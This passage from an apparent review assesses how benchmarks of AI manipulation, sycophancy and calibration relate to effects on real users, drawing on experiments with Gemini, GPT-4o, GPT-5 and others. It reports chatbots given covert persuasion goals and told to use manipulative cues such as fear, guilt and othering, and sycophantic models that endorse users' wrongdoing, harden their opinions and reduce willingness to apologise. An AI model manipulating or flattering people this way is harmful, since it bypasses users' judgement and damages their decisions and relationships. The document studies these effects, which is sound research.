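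The models' predictions were also only slightly more accurate than predicting the average shift for everyone. Their root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight, was between 20 and 22 points, compared with about 22 for that simple guess. GPT-4o reduced the error by roughly a tenth, and Llama 3.1 70B hardly reduced it at all.

Giving the models each person's demographic details and personality scores made little difference. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only DeepSeek's rose noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. Adding detailed user profiles to a benchmark would not necessarily make it better at predicting belief change.

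### When users notice

Manipulative language may predict belief change poorly because people can recognise it. Some of the same researchers interviewed 12 early testers while developing the warning system in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. The testers often noticed the chatbot's manipulation without help, so the researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment. A detector might give the cruder chatbot a higher score even though people found it easier to resist.

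In that experiment, on-screen warnings greatly reduced the shift in people's beliefs. People who saw them also considered the chatbot less reliable and less ethical. The warnings named the tactics in each reply and highlighted the relevant words, but they also revealed the hidden aim, so the experiment cannot show which part reduced the shift. After being warned that the chatbot was manipulative, some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that it had swayed them. Still, the same kind of manipulative reply can have very different effects depending on what else is on the screen, and a score based on the reply alone cannot reflect this.

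### Nine experiments in three countries

The Google DeepMind team tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. The 10,101 participants each completed one of three kinds of task:

- **Public policy:** they considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Afterwards they could sign a petition and give up part of a promised bonus as a donation.
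- **Finance:** they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a real bonus in their chosen strategy.
- **Health:** they compared two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. They could then ask to see a health adviser and trade some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

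The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two versions of the chatbot or to a set of flip cards. Both versions had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy. The researchers told one to use manipulative cues and the other not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The flip cards also favoured one side, so the study compared a one-sided chatbot with one-sided reading.

Participants who started out neutral or on the chatbot's side counted as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance towards the end of the scale, such as from 60 to 80. Those who started on the other side counted if they crossed the midpoint. The published counts give these results:

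| | Told to use cues | Not told to use cues | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: switched sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health: strengthened view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: switched sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other version. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes (the two measures of belief, petition signatures and donations). Both versions changed more beliefs and won more signatures than the flip cards did.

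This is good evidence against a large effect of manipulative cues on policy opinions, but it does not rule out a modest one. The difference in strengthened views was about one percentage point, with a 95% interval from roughly −4 to 6. Even the version told to manipulate used no cues in about 70% of its replies, so many participants may have had similar conversations whichever version they talked to.

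The two versions did differ on three of the eight outcomes in finance and health. The version told to use cues strengthened more people's preferences in both domains, and reversed more people's preferences in health. It did not lead significantly more people to spend money or seek advice in either domain. These exceptions show that the instruction could affect outcomes, but they provide little evidence about propensity, because the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the AI judge.

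The health result may also have little to do with manipulation. Participants rated the health chatbot's knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 when it wasn't told to use cues and 3.3 when it was. They also found the version told to use cues more helpful. The researchers suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it less engaging, and the longer instructions may have partly offset this. Lower engagement could also explain why the version not told to use cues strengthened fewer people's preferences than the flip cards did.

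How dangerous the chatbot looks in each domain depends on the comparison group. In finance, the odds of strengthening a preference were 4.8 times as high with the version told to use cues as with flip cards, while in health they were about the same. This makes the chatbot look far more powerful in finance, although it strengthened a larger share of people's preferences in health (59%, compared with 49%). The finance cards, which presented analysts' views, strengthened only 17% of preferences, while the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, strengthened 58%.

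Results also varied between countries. In the health and policy experiments, participants in India were less likely than those in Britain and the United States to strengthen their views, but more likely to sign up, seek advice or spend money. A manipulation score that predicted changes in belief could therefore still fail to predict where people are most likely to act.

### Cues that pull in different directions

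The researchers also looked at individual cues. People who encountered more appeals to fear and guilt tended to change their beliefs less, while those who encountered more "othering" (attributing bad qualities to an outside group or unfairly blaming it) tended to change them more. These were three of the most common cues. If some cues increase belief change and others reduce it, a total count could fail to predict belief change even though each cue has an effect.

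However, the associations are weak evidence for this explanation. The chatbot may have used fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting. Also, eight cues and four outcomes make 32 possible pairs, and the researchers did not correct these correlations for multiple testing, so one or two would be expected to appear significant by chance.

The labels are also uncertain. The AI judge was correct about 95% of the time on a set of clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set that included many borderline cases. On a small sample of the difficult cases, experts agreed with the judge barely more than expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15), and with ordinary people slightly less than expected by chance. The large gap between 30.3% and 8.8% probably holds despite this uncertainty, but small differences between individual cues may not.

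*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, also found that a type of appeal can reduce persuasion. An AI judge rated messages for their use of logic, emotion and authority. Stronger appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion in 32 conversations with GPT-5, a result that only just reached statistical significance, and in 750 earlier debates. Neither logic nor emotion was clearly related to the overall change in belief.

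Moore and colleagues also asked participants to rate their belief after every message. Of 84 participants whose ratings they grouped by pattern, 44 hardly changed their belief. The other 40 changed it a lot early in the conversation, then partly reverted. A moderate average shift therefore described neither group well, and a benchmark might need to predict which users will respond like the second group rather than how far a typical user's belief shifts.

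### Manipulation that fails

There would be a case for measuring manipulative language even if it never predicted belief change. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that he will let his children down if he doesn't buy life insurance. He ignores it and buys nothing. On the account in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the chatbot has still wronged him, because it tried to bypass his judgement instead of giving him reasons. The bank would not normally excuse a human salesperson for this just because the customer didn't buy.

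Behavioural tests also have practical advantages. A developer can run them before anyone outside the company uses the model. Experiments on outcomes take longer and can study only mild harms, because researchers cannot ethically trick people into losing their savings. The Google DeepMind team also argues that many small effects on individuals, which an experiment of ordinary size might not detect, could add up to a serious effect on society.

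This defence makes the accuracy of the labels more important. The team's definition of an appeal to fear, for example, requires the chatbot to exaggerate a danger or make one up, so a judge cannot apply it without knowing how serious the danger is. A warning that mixing two medicines could kill someone may be both frightening and justified.

The rates also depend heavily on the chatbot's instructions. The 8.8% came from a model that was not told to manipulate people but had a covert goal of changing their minds. In conversations with simulated users, the team also tested a version meant only to help the user reach a decision, and found cues in 1.9% of its replies. A rate measured under ordinary instructions is more relevant to a buyer who wants an ordinary assistant.

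### Comparing models by their influence

The bank needs to know how its candidate models differ in their effects on customers, but neither Shen and colleagues' dataset, PUPPET, nor the Google DeepMind experiments can show this. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared six widely used models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. It randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of the models about either political proposals or, as a control, travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

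Unlike most behavioural benchmarks, DeliberationBench bases its scores on changes in users' opinions. It compares those changes with the results of deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses policies in small groups. For example, if poll participants became more favourable to nuclear power, a chatbot whose users moved the same way would do well on that question. DeliberationBench used 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as energy, taxes, voting and rules for chatbots.

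Across these proposals, opinions tended to shift in the same direction after a chatbot conversation as after a deliberative poll. This pattern was significant for both the general political questions and those about AI, but it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views.

The models hardly differed in their influence. The difference was significant on only one of the 12 topics, and was no longer significant after correction for multiple testing. But people's opinions of the models clearly differed: they found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. A buyer who chose the model that users found least compelling would therefore have done little to reduce its influence on them.

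If the models really have the same effect on beliefs, no behavioural score can rank them by that effect. The study can't fully establish that they do, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so it could have missed moderate differences. The result may also depend on the instructions given to the models. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to persuade people, two releases of GPT-4o differed by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. A manipulation score might therefore be more useful for predicting what a model could do if a propagandist used it than for choosing between assistants with neutral instructions.

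DeliberationBench still needs an argument that deliberative polls are the right standard. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people can accept a fair process without agreeing on which opinions it should produce. They also acknowledge that poll organisers have to choose the reading material, that poll results go out of date, and that a well-informed chatbot might sometimes have a better influence than the poll did. In that case, the benchmark would give the model a lower score for helping its users.

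Even when deliberative polls and chatbot conversations move opinions in the same direction, they may influence people in different ways. Opinions became more similar after the polls but slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations, although this increase did not differ significantly from the control group's. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than fellow citizens do, but they did not test this.

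### AI stand-ins for persuaded people

Researchers who measure persuasion on people have to run a new study for every new model. Anthropic ran one in 2024 and found that the leading models were nearly as persuasive as people on emerging policy issues. Shen and colleagues cite it as one of the few earlier exceptions to the reliance on automated tests. Many researchers have since tried to replace the participants with language models, either by asking an AI judge which argument is more convincing or by having a simulated user argue with the chatbot and report its "belief".

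*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested language models against online discussions in which people had posted an opinion and confirmed whether a reply changed it. The strongest signs of a persuasive reply were the same for models and people, but finer ones differed. New content and assertive language swayed people more, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original topic and had certain kinds of formatting. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

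The last of these errors could matter for chatbots that cite experts. Moore and colleagues found that appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion in people. A developer who used a language model in place of users might therefore overestimate the influence of a chatbot that often cites authorities and underestimate the influence of one that plays on people's emotions.

Moore and colleagues tested simulated users more directly, by comparing how their beliefs and those of real participants changed over a conversation. An AI judge rated how human each set of responses looked, from 0 to 100. Real people averaged 80.0, and a language model with ordinary instructions to play a person averaged 64.7. The researchers then built a simulator that tracks several related beliefs, and it averaged 81.3. If a chatbot argues that short videos damage attention spans, for instance, the simulator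 first updates that belief, then works out how the change affects its belief that social media make people stupid, and then writes a reply.

This score is encouraging, but it shows only that another language model found the simulator's behaviour human-like. The choice of simulator also affected which chatbots appeared persuasive. With a deliberately naive persuader, the ordinary simulator moved 0.076 towards the persuader's position on a scale from 0 to 1, while the new one moved 0.069 away from it. The leading models also ranked differently with the two simulators. A leaderboard based on one simulated user may therefore partly measure how well chatbots persuade that particular simulator. This fits the weak agreement that Dementaviciute and colleagues found between automated persuasion tests.

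Simulated users can also distort measures of propensity. When the Google DeepMind team replaced its participants with language models, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the chatbot version told to use them, and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the version without that instruction. The team attributes this to differences in how real and simulated people behave in conversation. Some of the simulated users had instructions to resist the chatbot's suggestions, which may have led the chatbot to apply more pressure.

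The way researchers phrase the task can also change how easily a language model is persuaded. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, every model was harder to persuade when it judged the exchange as an outside observer than when it played the person who held the opinion. Two developers could therefore reach different conclusions about how persuasive a chatbot is if one used a language model as a judge and the other used the same model as a simulated user.

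## Sycophancy and its effects on judgement and relationships

Chatbots can also make people surer of what they already think. Many tests of sycophancy use questions with a right answer and measure, for example, whether a model abandons that answer when the user objects. But people also ask chatbots about quarrels with friends and family, where there is no reference answer. To score sycophancy in those conversations, researchers need another standard for how much agreement is too much.

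### Scoring agreement without an answer key

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used other people's answers as that standard. They define social sycophancy as excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can be sycophantic in this sense even when it disagrees with what the user says. If a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the model is affirming the user's actions by contradicting their claim.

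An AI judge, GPT-4o, labelled whether each reply explicitly endorsed the user's actions, explicitly declined to endorse them, or did neither. The action endorsement rate is the share of endorsements among replies with either of the first two labels. In an earlier version of the paper, which has the same title but only two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they excluded the other replies because the finer labels were unreliable. For a typical model, this left about 885 of 3,027 replies to everyday questions. The rate therefore doesn't show how often a model takes a side. A model that endorsed nine users, declined to endorse one and did neither for 90 would score 90%, the same as a model that endorsed 90 and declined to endorse ten. The researchers still found the same overall pattern when they counted the excluded replies in other ways.

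They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on three sets of texts:

- The first contained 3,027 requests for everyday advice. Answers by Reddit users and professional columnists endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher.
- The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the readers' verdict, taken from the top comment, went against the author, so the human endorsement rate is zero. On average, the models sided with the author in 51% of cases.
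- The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models endorsed 47% on average, with no human answers for comparison.

In summary, the paper reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the charts label each model with how far it is from the human rate. If so, the models affirmed the actions of about 87% of users who asked for everyday advice, more than twice the human rate.

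The Reddit result is harder to interpret. Models had to give a one-word verdict, and a model guessing at random would have sided with the post's author about half the time. The 51% could therefore reflect flattery, poor judgement or different ideas about manners. Presenting each conflict twice, once from each person's side, would help. A model guessing at random would side with both people in only a quarter of conflicts, while a very sycophantic one would do so in most.

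### What endorsement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the Reddit verdict against them. The first experiment (804 people) also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like. The second (801 people) varied whether participants believed an AI or a person had written the reply.

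In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. This table gives the estimated difference between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions, in points on seven-point scales:

| Outcome | Imagined conflict (style varied) | Imagined conflict (source varied) | Real conflict (live chat) |
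|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Willingness to repair combined answers to three questions about apologising, making the situation better and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with three-quarters of the others.

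A warm tone did not change the effect on conviction or willingness to repair, so a benchmark of human-like style would not have predicted that effect. People trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but it swayed them no more than the same reply labelled as AI.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, so the difference of 1.03 points in the live chats could come from approval raising people's conviction, criticism lowering it, or both. Cheng and colleagues note that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. In a later study, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot and tested 1,099 people after a single conversation about a conflict. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or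 consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. These outcomes differ from the ones in the table, but the result suggests that criticism may explain part of the earlier effect.

It is also unclear whether the live chats made people's judgement worse. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit verdict is a reason to think participants should have felt less sure of themselves. But nobody knows who was right in the 800 real conflicts, so some participants who talked to the critical version may have planned apologies they did not owe.

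### From two versions to eleven models

These experiments amount to a successful known-groups test, because sycophantic replies changed people's judgements and intentions. But GPT-4o produced the replies in all three experiments, so the results do not show whether a model's place in the 11-model comparison predicts how much its users change.

The test is more realistic than AnthroBench's in one respect, because the sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. But the critical version did not resemble those models.

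By a rough calculation, differences between commercial models would be much harder to detect. If the sycophantic version endorsed users 90% of the time and the critical version 10%, and users' conviction rises in a straight line with how often they were endorsed, then two models whose endorsement rates were 10 percentage points apart would differ by about 0.13 points in their users' conviction (1.03 × 10/80). The published confidence interval for the live chats implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the 0.13-point difference would need about 2,500 people per model, more than three times as many as took part in all the live chats.

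The endorsement rate doesn't measure whether a model's replies mention the other person's point of view, so two models with the same rate could also affect people differently. In the live chats, the sycophantic version raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the critical version. If that omission is what makes people less willing to apologise, a model that endorsed the user but also brought up the other person's feelings might do less damage.

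### The same chatbots on benchmarks and with people

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to testing whether benchmark scores predict effects on users. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, ran several sycophancy benchmarks on each, and then randomly assigned people to use them. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy first and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, the "soft" version to be supportive and criticise gently, and the "hard" version to agree even when that made it less accurate. The baseline had no special instructions.

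In one experiment, 200 people discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week. In another, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them after getting feedback. The first three rows below are benchmark scores, and the rest are human outcomes:

| | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that validated the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Replies that accepted the user's assumptions | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
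| Correct answers after repeated challenges | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Discussions that changed the person's opinion | 36% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Discussions that lowered the person's confidence | 14% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Improvement in emails (scale of 0 to 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The benchmarks clearly separated the versions, but neither how often opinions changed nor the final quality of the emails differed significantly between them. Users' ratings did not follow the benchmark order either. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version lower than the baseline for respect (by 0.78 points), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52). Their ratings of the baseline, soft and hard versions did not differ significantly, even though accuracy under pressure fell from 60% to 9% across the three.

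Each experiment had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed moderate effects on opinions. The email result is more precise, since the intervals rule out differences of much more than 0.2 points from the baseline. However, complaining about the wrong headphones is an easy task, and an AI grader marked the emails. A model's factual errors had little chance to do harm in either experiment. Someone who asked the hard version about a medicine and argued with a correct answer might have fared much worse.

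Which version was the most sycophantic also depended on the benchmark. When users said they liked a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 95% of comparisons, against 90% for the hard version. But when the researchers presented both sides of 1,591 conflicts, the hard version found neither person at fault in 63% of them. The baseline did so in 25%, the rate expected if each verdict were a coin flip. A buyer who wanted feedback on drafts would therefore need a different score from one who wanted advice on conflicts.

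### More extreme and more certain

Larger experiments on politics did find effects on opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes their set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans either discussed gun control with GPT-4o or, for comparison, chatted with it about cats and dogs. In the gun-control discussions, the researchers told the model to validate some people's views and question others', and gave it no instructions for the rest. The second experiment used GPT-5 and three other issues, including abortion and immigration.

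Conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty. The sycophantic chatbots also made people think more highly of themselves relative to the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy that a single score combines. Some chatbots gave participants facts, while others only expressed validation or disagreement. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for the effect on enjoyment. A benchmark that counts compliments may therefore predict how much people like a chatbot better than it predicts how extreme or certain their political views become. A chatbot could score well on such a benchmark by never praising users, yet still give them only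 evidence that supports their views.

These results may also help explain why Naveed and Fain found so little difference between their more agreeable versions. Opinions became more extreme in 19% of discussions with the objective version and in 26% to 28% of those with the other three. The baseline may already have been sycophantic enough that extra agreement had little effect.

### Three weeks of advice

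Ibrahim and Hafner's team studied how sycophancy affects relationships in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. In the first (228 people), participants wanted emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second (391 people), participants rated a sycophantic version of GPT-4o higher than a neutral one for these kinds of support, but not for useful information. In the third (592 people), those who had just discussed a problem with the sycophantic version expected that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them. They also felt less need to discuss the problem further.

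The fourth study tested whether such effects build up. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable plans or habits, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Language models tend to validate users even when not instructed to, so the researchers used a second model call to remove validating language from each of the neutral chatbot's replies.

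People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the group with the sycophantic chatbot than in the group with the neutral one. The group with the sycophantic chatbot was also less satisfied with real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). If we paired people at random, one from each group, the person with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied in about 56% of pairs.

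The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people, and their mood did not differ from the other chatbot groups'. They also did not differ significantly from the neutral group on three of the study's four main outcomes: how well they felt other people understood them, their intellectual humility, and how favourably they rated themselves. The fourth was the preference between AI and human advice. The social satisfaction result came from an exploratory measure, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

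Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction by making human company seem worse by comparison. People in the neutral group felt that other people understood them better than the chatbot did, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and the researchers estimate that this smaller gap explains 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But they did not randomly assign how well understood people felt, so something else could have affected both that feeling and satisfaction.

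The neutral group is the most useful part of the design for benchmarks because it shows that affirmation can have an effect even when the alternative is neutral rather than critical. But the study used only one underlying model and covered topics where uncritical support was likely to do harm. A sycophancy score might be less closely related to social satisfaction among people who mostly ask for recipes.

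### How much validation is too much?

Most of these experiments compared two or three levels of agreement, which is too few to show the shape of the relation. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, used five, in the manner of a dose-response experiment:

| Level | How the reply treats the user's view |
|---|---|
| Critical | Questions or criticises it |
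| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes it |
| Affirmative | Supports it to a limited, socially appropriate extent |
| Sycophantic | Takes the user's side and praises them |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Endorses it completely and glorifies it |

About 1,000 people read about several work or personal conflicts, each followed by a reply at one of the levels. They rated each reply on the Perceived AI Sycophancy Scale, which has six statements, including one that the assistant was just telling them what they wanted to hear. Perceived sycophancy rose with the level, most sharply between affirmative and sycophantic.

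Trust and perceived competence peaked between the critical and sycophantic extremes, as attachment peaked between the extremes in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Both were higher for neutral or affirmative replies than for critical ones, then fell as replies became sycophantic. Warmth usually peaked at the affirmative level, but in personal conflicts about relationships it rose again for the most extreme flattery.

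In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people trusted sycophantic replies more than critical ones. The findings are compatible if trust peaks at an intermediate level of sycophancy, because comparing a level below the peak with one above it can favour either. The strength of the flattery also matters. Yu and Rau had Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies to fit the definitions, and those at the top levels were openly effusive. For the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues used sycophantic replies that GPT-4o had written without being told to flatter. Yu and Rau's participants also read several replies in a row, which may have made the flattery easier to notice.

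The five-level study measured only what people thought of the replies, so it is unknown whether conviction or unwillingness to apologise also peaks at moderate levels of flattery. If these harms keep rising after trust starts to fall, extreme flattery might drive users away and so have less influence, and the most harmful chatbot could be one that flatters people as much as possible without losing their trust.

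### Do people and AI judges see the same sycophancy?

Cheng and colleagues chose in advance what counted as sycophancy. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, instead developed a questionnaire based on how people perceive it. They took nine possible components, including flattery, hedging and deference to authority, from earlier research and dictionary definitions, and wrote 30 statements about them. In the first study, 291 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on every statement.

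The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. They dropped weak statements, brought back some they considered theoretically important, and tested 16 on another 291 people. Eight remained, in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement about the conversation. In a third sample of 295 people, three groups fitted the ratings better than one, although the fit was fully satisfactory only after the researchers allowed for two statements with very similar meanings.

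As a known-groups test, the second and third samples read conversations with chatbots instructed to be either high or low in sycophancy. GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated all 838 conversations in the collection that these came from. The table gives the difference between the high and low versions on a five-point scale:

| | People (second study) | People (third study) | GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini |
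|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scale | 1.39 | 1.02 | 2.29 | 2.39 | 2.04 |
| Uncritical agreement | 1.76 | 1.19 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65 | 1.27 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 1.97 |
| Excitement | 0.42 | 0.40 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 1.85 |

People and AI judges agreed on which version was more sycophantic but not on how much more. The AI judges' ratings of the two versions differed about twice as much as people's did overall, and about five times as much for excitement. People apparently found the low-sycophancy chatbot almost as enthusiastic as the more sycophantic one, while the agreement and flattery may have affected the AI judges' ratings of everything else. The comparison isn't exact, because people in each study read only 16 of the conversations.

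Rehani and colleagues conclude that AI judges can do what human raters do. Their data support that conclusion for distinguishing between two chatbots designed to be different, but not for ranking commercial models that behave more alike.

Yu and Rau's results also don't show whether sycophancy scores predict users' later decisions. Four AI judges reproduced the order of the study's five levels, but their average ratings differed from people's. The researchers then had ten models reply to 20 real conflicts and had the same ten models score the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was rated the least sycophantic, and GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 the most. No people rated these replies, so the ranking has not been checked against users' perceptions either.

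A total sycophancy score can also combine traits that relate to trust in opposite ways. In both of Rehani and colleagues' later studies, people trusted chatbots less if they found them obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and more if they found them excited (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement was unrelated to trust. The whole scale correlated only weakly with trust (−0.08 and −0.11). These participants were reading someone else's conversation, and people may be quicker to notice flattery when it is aimed at another person.

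### Why users' preferences are a poor criterion

Validating a sycophancy benchmark against users' ratings could give the wrong answer, even though this would be the easiest method and companies already collect such ratings in large numbers. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats with 800 people, the more sycophantic version's replies were rated 0.46 points higher for quality, but that version also left people 0.49 points less willing to repair their relationships. The same data would therefore make more sycophancy look better if the criterion were quality and worse if it were willingness to repair.

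People tend to prefer a sycophantic chatbot even when one of the alternatives is neutral rather than harsh. In the fifth of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without being told which was which. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, whereas a third would have done so by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

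Asking users whether a chatbot is fair is not a reliable way to detect sycophancy. Participants in the live chats described the sycophantic version as objective or unbiased about as often as the critical one. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. The sycophantic chatbot, which made opinions more extreme, could therefore score better in a survey about bias.

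Training models to earn high ratings may also make them more sycophantic. This risk became public in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to correct sycophancy, because it makes people more willing to use a model again. Their experiments measured whether participants said they would return, which may not match what people do over months.

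Preferences still contain useful information. Feeling understood can be a benefit in itself, and people may ignore good advice from a chatbot they find disrespectful. Participants may have rated Naveed and Fain's objective version low because of how it disagreed, rather than because it disagreed at all. The experiments could not separate these two explanations. A developer might be able to improve how the chatbot disagrees while keeping it accurate.

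A customer satisfaction survey would show the bank whether people like the chatbot. But a customer might give top marks to a chatbot that approved their poor savings plan, so the bank would also have to check which account the customer opened.

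## Expressed confidence, trust and reliance

How sure a chatbot sounds affects whether a customer opens an account it recommends. Ideally, it would sound sure only when it is probably right. Calibration benchmarks test something close to this by comparing models' confidence in their answers with how often the answers are correct. They do not measure what users do after reading the answers.

### Calibration

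A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual score is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

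ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about savings. It states 90% confidence in 60 of its answers, of which 48 (80%) are right. It states 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 22 (55%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, where zero is a perfect score.

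This chatbot is right 70 times out of 100. If it stated 70% confidence in every answer, its ECE would fall to zero, but customers could no longer tell which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to express confidence, warns of this problem and also reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The chatbot's AUC is 0.64, but it would fall to 0.5, no better than chance, if the chatbot always stated 70%.

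The result also depends on whether researchers ask a model to rate its confidence or calculate its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27 for the stated confidence of four models, and 0.03 to 0.11 for their internal probabilities after a statistical correction. A model could therefore score well on a benchmark of internal probabilities even if its stated confidence misleads people.

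Users normally see words rather than either number. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people interpret unhedged statements as confident.

### Trust is not reliance

Trust is an attitude, such as the belief that a chatbot is competent and honest, while reliance is an action, such as opening the account it recommends. How often people follow a chatbot's advice overall does not show whether they rely on it appropriately.

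Suppose two chatbots each advise 100 customers, and each gives right advice to 80 of them and wrong advice to 20:

| | Chatbot A: followed | Chatbot A: not followed | Chatbot B: followed | Chatbot B: not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 68 | 12 | 52 | 28 |
| Wrong advice | 2 | 18 | 18 | 2 |

The chatbots are equally accurate, and 70 customers follow each one's advice. But only two of A's customers act on wrong advice, compared with 18 of B's. B's customers also ignore right advice more often, which can do harm too, for example when the advice is medical.

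### What people think a model knows

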